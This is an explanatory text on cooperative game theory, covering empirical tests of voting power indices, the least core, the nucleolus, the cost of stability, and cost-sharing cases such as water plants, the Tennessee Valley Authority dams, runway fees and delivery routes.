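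They then removed the national swings and reshuffled congressional districts at random into artificial states. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what coin-tossing predicts. Real elections differ because opinion moves together across regions and whole countries. To give every citizen the same power, a district's votes should be proportional to the square root of its population under coin-tossing, but roughly proportional to the population itself on the actual data. The study is strong evidence against using Banzhaf's model for millions of citizens. It doesn't test the Shapley–Shubik index, and it provides little evidence about a council of 27 governments.

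Leech compared the two indices using the shareholdings of 444 large British companies in 1985 and 1986, none of which had a majority owner. Nobody can observe a shareholder's power, so Leech relied on expert opinion. In their 1932 study of American corporations, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means found that about 20 per cent of the shares usually gave working control, and the London Stock Exchange's rules treated 30 per cent as a controlling stake. The largest shareholder's index should therefore be close to 1 almost always when the holding is above 30 per cent, often when it is between 20 and 30 per cent, and practically never when it is below 15 per cent.

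| Company | Largest holding | Second largest | Shapley–Shubik, largest | Banzhaf, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Life | 22.2% | 3.5% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Liberty | 22.6% | 22.6% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Securicor | 31.6% | 7.3% | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Bulgin | 31.0% | 22.2% | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Ropner | 41.0% | 6.0% | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The Banzhaf figures are normalised, and both columns assume that the shares Leech could not trace were held by as few shareholders as possible. The Banzhaf index distinguishes Sun Life, where the largest shareholder faces only small ones, from Liberty, where it faces another of equal size, but the Shapley–Shubik index barely does. Among the 19 companies with a largest holding above 40 per cent, the largest shareholder's Banzhaf index exceeded 0.95 in 18, while its Shapley–Shubik index exceeded 0.9 in three or four, depending on the assumption about the untraced shares. Leech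 rejected the Shapley–Shubik index and found no reason to reject the Banzhaf index.

Straffin's models explain the gap. Suppose one shareholder has 30 per cent of the votes and thousands of tiny shareholders have the rest. If each small shareholder votes by tossing a coin, almost exactly half of the other 70 per cent votes each way, and the large shareholder decides every vote. If the small shareholders all vote in favour with the same probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the large shareholder decides only when between 20 and 50 of the 70 percentage points are in favour. This happens with probability 30/70, or 43 per cent. In general the probability is w/(1 − w), where w is the large shareholder's fraction of the votes. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the IMF's Board of Governors, gives this limit and, citing Leech, advises against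 using the Shapley–Shubik index for bodies with one large member and many small ones.

Leech's result is convincing for influence over a company, but it doesn't cover votes on how to divide the profits, which Leech deliberately excluded and which the Shapley–Shubik index fits best. The benchmarks are also rules of thumb, and the Banzhaf index met one of them only loosely. Under that benchmark, the index should often exceed 0.9 when the largest holding is between 20 and 30 per cent, but it did so in only 7 or 14 of the 85 such companies, depending on the assumption about the untraced shares.

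Earlier tests, which Leech lists, also gave mixed results. William Riker found that French deputies who changed parties in 1953 and 1954 did not gain power by the Shapley–Shubik index. Steven Brams found that the Banzhaf index better matched the outcomes of disagreements between the US House and Senate. In the European Union, a 2004 study by Heikki Kauppi and Mika Widgrén found that power politics could explain up to 90 per cent of countries' shares of the budget. Petróczy and Csató, who cite the study, think the true figure may be lower. Felsenthal and Machover would expect the Shapley–Shubik index to do well in this case, because a budget is a prize.

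*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* describes an experiment in which people traded votes in supervised chat rooms, which removed most other political influences. Two standard indices matched the power that blocks of votes gave the participants, while other indices and simple proportionality did not.

Real voters also have known opinions, which neither index takes into account. In *Theoretical vs. empirical power indices*, Badinger, Mühlböck and colleagues (2014) estimated the positions of the 27 EU governments from Council votes between 1993 and 2011 and used these positions to recalculate both indices. According to the working paper version, the results often differed significantly from the standard indices when countries voted individually. When countries voted in blocs, the differences tended to disappear as the blocs grew, except for the Shapley–Shubik index.

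## Measuring how strongly groups can object to a division

However the three firms divide their 120, some pair could gain by leaving. The size of that gain is the pair's objection, and it depends on the division. *A Cooperative Game-Theoretic Framework for Real-Time Deviation Settlement in Local Energy Communities* (2026) calls a group's objection its "complaint".

### Auditing a Shapley division

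For every group except the one containing everyone, the strength of its objection to a division is what its members could earn on their own minus what they receive. The firms' Shapley values are 46, 40 and 34.

| Group | Worth | Receives | Objection | Objection ÷ worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 0 | 46 | −46 | |
| Firm 2 | 0 | 40 | −40 | |
| Firm 3 | 0 | 34 | −34 | |
| Firms 1 and 2 | 96 | 86 | 10 | 10.4% |
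| Firms 1 and 3 | 84 | 80 | 4 | 4.8% |
| Firms 2 and 3 | 72 | 74 | −2 | −2.8% |

Firms 1 and 2 have the largest objection, because they could each gain 5 by leaving. Firms 1 and 3 could gain 4 between them by leaving, and firms 2 and 3 would lose.

The last column is useful when the worths are estimates. If firms 1 and 3 would earn 5 per cent less than estimated, they have no objection. Firms 1 and 2 would lose their objection only if their estimate were more than 10 per cent too high, so they are the first concern for anyone who wants to keep the Shapley division.

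### The least core

The three pairs' objections always add up to 12, so the largest is at least 4. It equals 4 only when all three objections are 4, which means the pairs receive 92, 80 and 68. The only division that does this is 52, 40 and 28.

The least core is the set of divisions that make the largest objection as small as possible. A linear programme finds it:

minimise e

subject to: the shares of the members of S add up to at least v(S) − e, for every group S except the whole one, and all the shares add up to v(N)

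*Enabling inter-area reserve exchange through stable benefit allocation mechanisms* (2019) notes that the Shapley value need not lie in the least core. In the example of the firms, moving 6 from firm 3 to firm 1 turns the Shapley division into the least-core division. Moving the 6 to firm 2 instead would satisfy firms 1 and 2 as a pair equally well, but the joint objection of firms 1 and 3 would rise to 10.

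The least core often contains many divisions. The four companies in the market study have 100 to divide, but company 1 could earn 32 alone and the other three could earn 88 together. These two objections always add up to 20, so the largest objection is at least 10, and it can be 10 only if company 1 receives 22. The other three can split the remaining 78 in any way that gives company 2 at most 34, company 3 at most 31 and company 4 at most 15.

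### The nucleolus

David Schmeidler introduced the nucleolus in 1969 to pick a single division. It minimises the largest objection, then the next largest among the divisions that remain, and so on.

For the four companies, the first step fixes the objections of company 1 alone and of the other three together at 10 each. The largest remaining objections then come from three groups: companies 1, 2 and 3; companies 1, 2 and 4; and companies 3 and 4. With company 1's share fixed at 22, these three objections add up to 28, so the largest of them is smallest when each is 9.33. Only one division achieves this: 22, 33.33, 30.33 and 14.33. For the three firms, the least core contains only the division 52, 40 and 28, so this is also the nucleolus.

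Many authors consider only divisions that give each member at least what it could get alone. Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura (2019), in *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set*, show that this restriction makes no difference in a superadditive game. It does matter for the four companies. Their separate worths add up to exactly 100, so the restricted version must pay them 32, 25, 27 and 16, which leaves companies 2, 3 and 4 with an objection of 20.

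Elon Kohlberg found a way to check a proposed nucleolus without solving for it. The groups with the largest objection must form a balanced collection, which must stay balanced when the groups with the next largest objection are added, and so on down the list. When the firms receive 52, 40 and 28, the three pairs tie for the largest objection, and weights of 1/2 balance them. Under the Shapley division, only the pair of firms 1 and 2 has the largest objection. No weights can balance that pair alone because it leaves out firm 3. A small transfer from firm 3 to the other two would reduce the pair's objection.

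If the core is not empty, it contains the nucleolus. Any division in the core leaves no group with a positive objection, and the nucleolus makes the largest objection as small as possible, so it leaves none either. The Shapley value is not chosen to minimize objections, so it can fall outside the core. In the game whose only stable division is 50, 40 and 30, the nucleolus is that division, but the Shapley value is different.

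Nguyen's *The Fairest Core in Cooperative Games with Transferable Utilities* measured how often the Shapley value misses the core in random networks whose members share the cost of connecting to a common source. Games of this type always have a stable division, but the Shapley value was stable in only 23 per cent of the networks. It was stable in 36 to 62 per cent of networks with five members, depending on the network's density, and in at most 20 per cent of those with twenty.

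### Consistency

If some members settle for their nucleolus shares first, applying the nucleolus again to the rest gives them the same shares as before. Suppose firm 3 accepts its 28, and firms 1 and 2 then divide the remaining 92. Either of them could still work with firm 3 by paying it 28, so firm 1 could get 84 − 28 = 56 without firm 2, and firm 2 could get 72 − 28 = 44 without firm 1. Those claims exceed 92 by 8. If each firm gives up 4, they get 52 and 40 again.

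The Shapley value fails this test. If firm 3 takes 34, the others have 86 to divide and claims of 50 and 38, so they would settle on 49 and 37 instead of 46 and 40. (The Shapley value passes a different version of the test, which Hart and Mas-Colell proposed.)

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler used consistency to solve a puzzle in the Talmud. Three creditors claim 100, 200 and 300 from an estate that is too small to pay them in full. If the estate is 100, they share it equally. If it is 300, each gets half of their claim. If it is 200, they get 50, 75 and 75, which scholars had attributed to a copying error. Aumann and Maschler showed in 1985 that all three divisions are the nucleolus of a game in which a group's worth is whatever remains after everyone else's claims have been paid in full.

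### What the nucleolus gives up

A member can contribute more and receive less. *Monotonic core solutions* (Arin, 2010) uses a game with four members and a total of 24. The groups {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4} and all groups of three are worth 12, and every other group except the whole one is worth 0. The members' positions are symmetric, so the nucleolus gives them 6 each. If the worth of {2, 3, 4} rises to 24, members 2, 3 and 4 contribute more than before, but the only stable division becomes 0, 0, 12 and 12, so member 2's share falls from 6 to 0. The Shapley value gives 3, 7, 7 and 7, which raises the shares of all three but lets {2, 3, 4} gain 3 in total by leaving.

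Changing the rule cannot avoid this. Suppose a rule always picks a stable division when there is one and never cuts a member's share when only groups containing that member improve. Raising the value of {2, 3, 4} to 24 leaves member 2 with 0, so the rule must have given member 2 at most 0 in the original game. Raising each of the other groups of three shows the same for members 1, 3 and 4, which is impossible because the four shares add up to 24. Housman and Clark (1998) proved in *Core and monotonic allocation methods* that no such rule exists for four or more members, extending Young's result for five or more. With three members, infinitely many such rules exist.

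One variant, the per-capita nucleolus, divides each objection by the number of members in the group. Unlike under the ordinary nucleolus, no member's share falls when only the total rises. But a member's share can still fall when their contributions grow in other ways. In a six-member game of Arin's, the total rises from 10 to 12, and the worth of the group without member 6 rises from 4 to 8. Both changes favour member 1, but member 1's share falls from 5 to 4.10.

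The nucleolus is also harder to calculate than the least core. *Simplifying the Kohlberg Criterion on the Nucleolus* (2016) attributes this to having to minimise 2ⁿ objections in order. In practice, people solve a sequence of linear programmes. The first finds the least core. The next holds fixed the objections that cannot change within it and minimises the largest of the others, as in the four companies' case. *Flow Games with Public Arcs* (2026) notes that each programme removes at least one dimension, so at most n are needed, but each may have a condition for almost every group.

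### Paying members to stay or charging them to leave

The least core and the nucleolus divide the members' joint result. An outside sponsor can instead add to that result by paying a subsidy called the cost of stability. For the three firms, the subsidy is 6, which supports payments of 54, 42 and 30. The sponsor pays it only if no firm leaves.

If there is no sponsor, the firms can make leaving expensive. How much they have to charge depends on the form of the charge.

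| Measure | Smallest amount that works | Division it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy from outside | 6 | 54, 42, 30 |
| Exit fee for each group that leaves | 4 | 52, 40, 28 |
| Exit fee for each firm that leaves | 2 | 52, 40, 28 |
| Tax on what a departing group earns | 4.8% | 51.4, 40, 28.6 |

*Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs* (Zou, Uetz and colleagues, 2023) shows that the subsidy, the fee per member and the tax are three versions of the same calculation. The subsidy is always the number of members times the smallest fee per member, here 3 × 2 = 6. *An Extension of the Core Solution Concept* (Gómez, 2003) explains the tax as a loan. The firms borrow 6, divide 126 in the stable way and repay the loan in proportion to their shares. If they repay it equally instead, they get the division that the fee per firm supports.

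A flat fee for each group has to be calculated separately, but it sets limits on the subsidy. If the largest objection in the least core is e, paying every member an extra e satisfies every group, so the subsidy is at most n × e. It is at least n/(n − 1) × e, because if the members repay the subsidy in equal shares, no group ends up short by more than n − 1 shares. For the firms, the subsidy is therefore between 6 and 12. Zou and colleagues also cite an upper limit of √n × e for superadditive games, which is 6.9 here.

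The members can combine an exit fee with a subsidy. With an exit fee of f per group, the firms need a subsidy of 6 − 1.5f from the sponsor, so a fee of 2 halves the subsidy from 6 to 3.

Gómez prefers a tax to a flat fee because a flat fee can exceed everything a small group earns, while a tax takes only a fraction. In one example, the smallest fee that works is 4/3, but one member alone earns only 1. Under a tax, a loss of 2 also counts as more serious for a group worth 4 than for a group worth 100, which is sensible if a group's reason to leave depends on the relative gain.

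Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009) prove in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* that the subsidy needed in a superadditive game with n members is at most √n − 1 times the total, and that some games come close to this limit. Suppose that seven members form seven groups of three, that any two groups share exactly one member, and that each group can win a prize of 1 on its own. The members of each group must then receive at least 1 between them. Each member belongs to three groups, so adding the seven conditions shows that the members need at least 7/3 in total. A sponsor would have to add 4/3, which is more than the prize itself. In a superadditive game whose members are interchangeable, doubling the total is always enough.

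Bachrach and colleagues also study votes in which members have different weights. Calculating the subsidy exactly is coNP-complete if the weights can be very large, but they give a fast method that comes as close to the exact figure as the sponsor wants.

### Combining stability with the Shapley value

When the least core contains many divisions, the members can use fairness to choose among them. Nguyen picks the point of the least core nearest to the Shapley value. In *Fair Least Core* (2024), Fioriti, Bigi and colleagues consider any rule that maximises a suitable measure of fairness over the least core. Their main example picks the division with the least variance, the one nearest to equal shares. The sale of the painting shows how these rules differ.

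| Rule | Seller | Keener buyer | Other buyer | Largest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 58.33 | 33.33 | 8.33 | 8.33 |
| Least core, nearest to Shapley value | 62.50 | 37.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Least core, least variance | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleolus | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The nucleolus sets the price at 75, halfway between the two buyers' limits of 50 and 100. The least-variance rule sets it at 50, the lowest stable price, which evens out the shares but gives the seller as little benefit from the buyers' competition as the core allows. Choosing the point nearest to the Shapley value preserves more information about each player's contribution.

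Nguyen proves that this point is always unique, gives interchangeable members equal shares, gives nothing to members who add nothing to any group, and never gives a member less than another who contributes less to every group. The proofs still work if equal shares replace the Shapley value. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026), which pays creators for their contributions to AI-generated content, uses a similar rule, the egalitarian least core, which has all of the Shapley value's properties except additivity.

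In Nguyen's random networks, the stable division nearest to the Shapley value had a correlation of about 0.99 with it. The first stable division the software found had a correlation of about 0.65, and the one furthest from the Shapley value only 0.29. Requiring stability therefore reduced fairness very little in these games, but only when the stable division was chosen well. With twenty members, computing the Shapley value by brute force took more than 26 minutes, and finding the nearest stable division then took about a second. If the Shapley value is estimated, the error in the final division is no larger than the error in the estimate.

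A unique answer also matters in practice. When Fioriti and colleagues computed an ordinary least-core division by two methods, the members' shares could differ widely between the two, while the least-variance division came out almost the same. Their method adds conditions only as needed and handled communities of up to 100 members.

All these rules put stability first and use fairness only to choose between equally stable divisions. The least core for the three firms is a single point, so every rule gives 52, 40 and 28, however much weight the firms want to put on the Shapley value.

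### Dividing within separate groups

The members can also split into several groups, each of which divides its own worth. *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures* (Aumann and Dreze, 1974) extended the standard solutions to this case. A member's Shapley value then depends only on what happens inside that member's group, while the core still requires that nobody can gain by forming a new group across the old boundaries.

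This suits the four companies, since company 1 can keep its 32 while the others share 88. The Shapley values of companies 2, 3 and 4, calculated as if company 1 did not exist, are 25, 40 and 23, and no group objects to this division either. The Shapley value of the whole group would give company 2 more, 29.42, but companies 2, 3 and 4 would then have an objection of 13.25.

Splitting up would make the objections stronger. If firms 1 and 2 work together and firm 3 gets nothing, they can keep the largest objection as small as possible by dividing their 96 into 54 and 42. Even then, firm 3 could offer either of them a partnership that earns the two partners 30 more than they have now, whereas the objections under the nucleolus are only 4.

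The comparison changes if every group has to use the same rule to divide its worth. Shenoy's *On Coalition Formation* studies which groups form under that assumption. If the rule is the Shapley value, any pair of firms splits its earnings equally, so firms 1 and 2 would get 48 each as a pair, compared with 46 and 40 in the whole group. Both would leave the whole group, and firm 3 could not persuade either to pair with it instead, because firm 1 would then get only 42 and firm 2 only 36.

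If all groups must use the nucleolus, pairs still split equally, but the whole group divides its 120 into 52, 40 and 28. Firm 2 would like to leave with firm 1, but firm 1 would lose 4. No two firms would both gain by leaving, so the venture holds together even though its core is empty. This holds only if firms can't offer one another special terms. If they could, firm 2 could propose a split of 54 for firm 1 and 42 for itself, and both would gain.

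### Matching the measure to the situation

If members can leave freely and bargain over terms, the nucleolus is the natural starting point, since it makes the largest objection any group can raise as small as possible. The size of the largest objection also matters, because a gain of 4 from leaving may not cover the legal fees and lost time of setting up a new venture, in which case the division is stable in practice.

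Members bound by a contract can keep the Shapley value if leaving costs enough. A penalty of 10 for each departing group would make the division 46, 40 and 34 stable, and so would a tax of about 10.4 per cent on the group's earnings. The charge should take the same form as the real costs of leaving, with a flat fee for a cost the group pays once, such as registering a new company, and a fee per member for costs each member pays, such as replacing equipment. *Approximate Stability of Subadditive Games and Traveling Salesman Games* (2025) studies flat fees when members share the cost of a route.

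The cost of stability is the right measure for a sponsor who wants everyone to work together, such as a government supporting a joint research centre. The sponsor should compare the subsidy with what it would lose if the group broke up. Zou and colleagues point out that when the core is not empty, the same calculation gives the largest tax the members could pay without anyone leaving. Bachrach and colleagues extend the measure to sponsors who care only about keeping certain separate groups, or one particular group, together.

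If the components cannot leave, as with two cameras or a set of software libraries, the audit can still identify any set that receives less credit than it would earn on its own, but this shortfall is not a reason to change the shares.

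## Worked example: sharing the cost of joint facilities

Three towns need treated water, and there are three possible sites for a plant. Each plant can supply only two of the towns. Plant 1-2, which serves towns 1 and 2, costs 60 million, plant 1-3 costs 72 million and plant 2-3 costs 84 million. The towns are dividing a bill, so a group objects when its members pay more in total than they would without the others, and the excess is called the group's overcharge.

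A town on its own builds the cheapest plant that reaches it and leaves half the capacity unused. Two towns together build the plant that serves them both. The three towns together need two plants, and the cheapest two cost 132 million. The table compares these costs with two ways of dividing the 132 million.

| Group | Plants | Cost | Shapley charges | Overcharge | Nucleolus charges | Overcharge |
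|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 1-2 | 60 | 36 | −24 | 32 | −28 |
| Town 2 | 1-2 | 60 | 42 | −18 | 44 | −16 |
| Town 3 | 1-3 | 72 | 54 | −18 | 56 | −16 |
| Towns 1 and 2 | 1-2 | 60 | 78 | 18 | 76 | 16 |
| Towns 1 and 3 | 1-3 | 72 | 90 | 18 | 88 | 16 |
| Towns 2 and 3 | 2-3 | 84 | 96 | 12 | 100 | 16 |
| All three | 1-2 and 1-3 | 132 | 132 | 0 | 132 | 0 |

### The missing 24 million

As with the three firms, adding up the limits for the three pairs shows that a stable division can collect at most (60 + 72 + 84) / 2 = 108. Charges of 24, 36 and 48 raise that much without overcharging any group, but the bill is 132, so the core is empty.

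No way of splitting up would cost the three towns less than the 132 they pay together. The core is empty because they can only build whole plants. If they could build half of each plant at half the price, they would pay 30 + 36 + 42 = 108, and every town would get half its water from each of two plants. Michel Goemans and Martin Skutella showed in 2004 that for facility problems in general, including those where customers also pay to connect to a plant, the core is non-empty exactly when allowing fractional plants would not lower the total cost.

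The shortfall can be much smaller. In an example from Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, one member alone pays 6, any two together pay 7, and all three pay 11. A stable division can collect at most 10.5 of the 11.

A regional government could end all the objections by paying the missing 24 million, about 18 per cent of the bill. Without that subsidy, the towns must cover the shortfall themselves. If each adds 8 million to its stable charge, they pay 32, 44 and 56 million, which is the nucleolus. Every pair then pays 16 million more than it would on its own, and no division can make the largest overcharge smaller.

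Each town's Shapley charge is the average of what it adds to the bill when it joins first, second and last. Town 1 adds 60 million if it joins first, nothing if it joins second, because the plant already there can serve it too, and 48 million if it joins last, so it pays 36 million. Town 2 adds 60 million if first, 6 million on average if second and 60 million if last, so it pays 42 million. Town 3 adds 72 million if first, 18 million on average if second and 72 million if last, so it pays 54 million. The largest overcharge is 18 million, only 2 million more than the minimum. Town 1 would still prefer the nucleolus, which charges it 4 million less and the other two towns more.

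### Dividing the cost or the saving

The towns would pay 192 if each built its own plant, so they save 60 by building jointly. Towns 1 and 2 can save 60 as a pair, as can towns 1 and 3, while towns 2 and 3 can save 48. The Shapley value divides the joint saving into 24 for town 1 and 18 each for towns 2 and 3. Subtracting these amounts from the separate costs of 60, 60 and 72 again gives charges of 36, 42 and 54.

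The normalised Banzhaf index, which averages over groups and then rescales, gives two different answers.

| | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Banzhaf value of the cost | 27 | 33 | 45 | 105 |
| Charge, rescaled to 132 | 33.9 | 41.5 | 56.6 | 132 |
| Raw Banzhaf value of the saving | 33 | 27 | 27 | 87 |
| Saving, rescaled to 60 | 22.8 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 60 |
| Charge after that saving | 37.2 | 41.4 | 53.4 | 132 |

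The raw values are consistent. Town 1's raw charge of 27 is its separate cost of 60 minus its raw saving of 33. The disagreement comes from the rescaling. The raw charges fall 27 short of the bill, and rescaling them adds most to the highest charges. The raw savings exceed the available saving by the same amount, and rescaling them takes most from town 1, which has the largest saving. Town 1 would therefore argue for dividing the cost, and town 3 for dividing the saving.

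The towns may also disagree about which costs belong in the joint bill. Suppose that town 3 needs local pipes, which cost 50 whatever the other towns do. If the joint bill includes the pipes, town 3 pays 50 more under the Shapley value or the nucleolus, and the other towns' charges do not change. Under the normalised Banzhaf index, the towns pay 31.7, 38.7 and 111.5. Town 3 then pays about 61.5 towards the plants instead of 56.6, only because the bill includes its pipes. Dividing the saving from cooperation instead of the bill avoids this, because the pipes cost the same whether or not the towns cooperate.

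The boundary between joint and local costs is unclear in practice. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1980), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, studied Swedish municipalities planning a shared water supply. Some had to pump water up to a local reservoir, at a cost that depended partly on the pressure in the shared network.

### The dams of the Tennessee Valley

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US federal agency founded in 1933, built dams that improved navigation, controlled floods and generated power. These three purposes are the members of the game. The agency's founding law required its board to divide the cost of certain plants among the purposes. The division mattered politically because the government was using the TVA's electricity prices as a yardstick for those of private companies. Critics suspected that the agency would make its power look cheap by charging most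 of its costs to navigation and flood control. Time magazine reported that the agency eventually charged power with 52 per cent of the 94.1 million dollars it had spent on its first three dams.

In a 1942 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the economist Joseph Ransmeier proposed that no purpose should be charged more than the cost of a dam built for it alone, and that no two purposes should together be charged more than the cost of a dam built for both. These are the conditions for the core, which game theorists defined a decade later.

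Young reproduces the costs from Ransmeier's study. In millions of dollars, navigation alone would cost 163.5, flood control 140.8 and power 250.1. Navigation and flood control together would cost 301.6, navigation and power 378.8, flood control and power 367.4, and all three 412.6. *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems* (Tijs and Driessen, 1986) gives formulas for the methods that the agency's engineers and economists considered. The methods first charge each purpose its separable cost, the amount by which the total would fall if the project left that purpose out. These add up to 190.0, so 222.6 of common cost remains. The equal-charge method splits it equally. The alternative-cost-avoided method splits it in proportion to each purpose's cost alone minus its separable cost.

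| Charges (millions of dollars) | Navigation | Flood control | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable cost | 45.2 | 33.8 | 111.0 |
| Equal charge | 119.4 | 108.0 | 185.2 |
| Alternative cost avoided | 117.5 | 99.2 | 196.0 |
| Shapley value | 117.8 | 100.8 | 194.0 |
| Nucleolus | 116.2 | 93.5 | 202.8 |
| Cost alone | 163.5 | 140.8 | 250.1 |

All four divisions are stable. With three members, a division is stable exactly when every charge lies between the separable cost and the cost alone, because overcharging a pair is the same as charging the third member less than its separable cost. The engineers' method gives charges within 2 million of the Shapley charges. *Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects*, a 1943 engineering paper, explains why the choice mattered less than the politics suggested. Large changes in how the purposes split the common cost change their shares of the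 total much less. In the table, replacing the equal split with the proportional one raises power's share of the common cost from 33 to 38 per cent, but its share of the total only from 45 to 47.

The TVA maintained that it had used judgement and no single formula, which Ransmeier compared to a "trance method". According to Young, it used a variant of the alternative-cost method and rounded the results. Water engineers still use a refined version, the separable costs–remaining benefits method, which also takes account of what each purpose is worth. The two methods agree when every purpose is worth at least what it would cost on its own, as is the case here. Heaney and Straffin (1981), in *Game theory and the Tennessee Valley Authority*, connect the engineers' practice with the core, the nucleolus and Dermot Gately's later idea of minimizing the members' incentive to disrupt the agreement.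 The connection is that the engineers' method divides the saving in proportion to how much of it would disappear if each member left.

Young also raises the total cost to 515 million and leaves the alternatives unchanged. The Shapley charges become 152.0, 134.9 and 228.1, so navigation and power together pay 1.3 million more than a project for just those two would cost. The engineers' method and the nucleolus are still stable. If the total rises by another 3 million, the charge for power falls by 169,000 dollars under the engineers' method, while each charge rises by 1 million under the Shapley value.

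The core of this game is empty when the joint project costs more than 519.6 million. That is what one dam for flood control and another for the other two purposes would cost together, so above that total the joint project would not be worth building. The core of the three towns' game is empty even though no other plan costs less than their joint one.

### When the engineers' method fails

The separable costs of the three towns are 48, 60 and 72, which add up to 180, but the bill is only 132. The core is therefore empty, because any division in the core must charge each town at least its separable cost. The engineers' method must refund the difference of 48. Town 1 receives the whole refund because it is the only town whose stand-alone cost exceeds its separable cost. The charges are then 0, 60 and 72, so towns 2 and 3 together pay 132 for a service they could get for 84 without town 1.

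With more than three members, the engineers' method can produce an unstable division even when a stable one exists. The Swedish study covered 18 municipalities, which can form 262,143 groups, so Young and colleagues merged them into six units according to geography and existing pipelines. They estimated that a joint system would cost 83.82 million kronor. Under the engineers' method, three neighbouring units would together pay 29.80 million, although they could supply themselves for 27.26 million.

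This happens because the method counts only the cost each unit adds when it joins last. Two other units, one around Malmö and one around Trelleborg, appeared to add only 12.89 and 14.06 million, because once the system reached one of them it was cheap to extend it to the other. Serving both added 34.87 million, more than the two figures combined, and the remaining units had to cover part of the difference. The Shapley value also overcharged the three neighbours, but only by 0.43 million. The nucleolus overcharged nobody, but one unit's charge would fall by 0.49 million if the total cost rose by 4 million.

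Planners had been charging by population, which is easier to explain. Under that rule, the unit around Malmö would pay 34.22 million, although it could supply itself for 20.81 million.

### Runways and roads

An airport has to build its runway long enough for the largest aircraft that lands there. The cost of a group of aircraft is therefore the cost of a runway for its largest member. Suppose three aircraft need runways costing 12, 18 and 24. All three use the first stretch, which costs 12, so they pay 4 each for it. The two larger aircraft pay 3 each for the next stretch, which costs 6, and the largest pays 6 for the rest. The charges are 4, 7 and 13.

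These are the Shapley charges. Stephen Littlechild and Guillermo Owen proved the formula in 1973 in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, and noted that somebody had already proposed the same rule for landing fees without using game theory. The division is always stable, because a group that left would have to pay the full cost of every stretch it uses, and the formula never charges it more than that. *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees–Revisited* starts from properties that seem natural for runway charges and proves that only the Shapley value has them all.

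Young gives figures for Birmingham airport in 1968–69. A runway for the Fokker Friendship, the least demanding aircraft, cost £65,899 a year, and one for the Boeing 707 cost £117,676. The Shapley charge per landing was £4.86 for the Friendship and £162.24 for the 707, about 33 times as much, although the 707's runway cost less than twice as much. The 707 landed only 22 times that year, and the last £2,236 of the annual runway cost was split among those landings alone, at about £102 each.

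Littlechild and Thompson (1977), in *Aircraft Landing Fees*, proposed charges of this kind for airports with negligible congestion, which they considered to be most airports. At a crowded airport, a small aircraft also takes a landing slot that a larger one could have used, and the formula does not charge for that.

The same reasoning applies to roads that branch but never form a loop. Borm, Hamers and Hendrickx (2001) show in *Operations Research Games* that the core then consists of every division that splits the cost of each stretch among the people who use it, in any proportions. They explain two of these divisions with a story about neighbours who paint the markings on their roads.

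The road from a community centre to house 1 takes one person 12 days to paint. From house 1, a road of 5 days leads to house 2 and another of 6 days to house 3, and a road of 3 days runs from house 3 to house 4. The four owners paint at the same speed, and each stops when the route between their house and the centre is finished. If they all start at the centre and work towards home, the owners of houses 1 to 4 paint for 3, 8, 6 and 9 days, which are the Shapley charges. Suppose instead that they work as close to home as possible, but can't paint the last road to their house until the route to the previous house is finished. The owner of house 4 then starts between houses 1 and 3 while the others paint the first road, and they work for 4, 9, 5 and 8 days, which is the nucleolus.

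On a runway or a branching road, a newcomer never adds more to the cost of a larger group than to that of a smaller group inside it, because the larger group already needs every stretch that the smaller one does. This is the cost version of a convex game, in which the Shapley value is always stable. The three towns lack this property because town 2 adds nothing to the cost of town 1 alone but 60 to the cost of towns 1 and 3 together.

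### Sharing the cost of a route

Young describes a mathematician who travels from Washington to lecture in New York, Boston and Chicago. The fare would be 120 dollars for New York alone, 180 for Boston and 420 for Chicago. It would be 180 for New York and Boston, 480 for New York and Chicago, 510 for Boston and Chicago, and 540 for all three. The Shapley charges are 60 for New York, 105 for Boston and 375 for Chicago. They are stable because no city or pair of cities is charged more than the fare for its own separate trip.

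Young then asks whether the members should be the sponsors or the lectures. If each lecture counts as a member, and there are two in New York, three in Boston and one in Chicago, then New York pays 52, Boston 123 and Chicago 365. Boston pays 18 more than when the sponsors are the members, although the fare and the route are the same.

Finding the cheapest round trip is the travelling salesman problem, so the game of dividing its cost is called a travelling salesman game. *Approximate Stability of Subadditive Games and Traveling Salesman Games*, a December 2025 paper, collects the results on when such a game can have an empty core. If every journey costs the same in both directions, the core is never empty with up to five members besides the starting point, but it can be empty with six or more. If the cost depends on the direction, for example because of one-way streets, the core can be empty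 with four members but not with three.

The paper grew out of work with French farmers who share a vehicle to deliver their produce and might get a subsidy from the local government. It proves that a subsidy of half the cost of the route is always enough. The proof replaces the route with the cheapest network of roads that connects all the farms to the client.

- Removing one leg from any round trip leaves a connected network, so for every group the cheapest network costs no more than the cheapest round trip.
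- The cost of a cheapest network always has a stable division. Charges that no group would object to in the network game are also acceptable in the route game, where every group's alternative costs at least as much.
- A driver who follows every road in the network once in each direction visits all the farms and gets home. The cheapest round trip therefore costs at most twice as much as the network, and the network charges cover at least half of it.

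The paper states the theorem for all travelling salesman games, but the last step works only if a road costs the same in both directions.

It also cites a stronger result by Alejandro Toriello and Nelson Uhan, who showed in 2013 that a subsidy of a third of the cost is enough. If a long-standing conjecture about the travelling salesman problem is true, a quarter is enough. If the farmers receive no subsidy and divide the shortfall equally, Toriello and Uhan's result means that no group pays more than its own cost plus a third of the average charge for each of its members. A third is the worst-case limit, and a particular route may need much less.

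Finding the exact subsidy is hard, because a farmers' association would have to calculate the best route for every possible group. The farmers' own complaints were narrower. Some thought they would pay less by delivering alone, and others thought that certain members cost the association too much. The paper therefore also studies a weaker test that covers only single members and groups that lack one member. If no division passes this test, the smallest subsidy that would make one pass is

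c(N) − [the sum of c(N without j) over all members j] / (n − 1)

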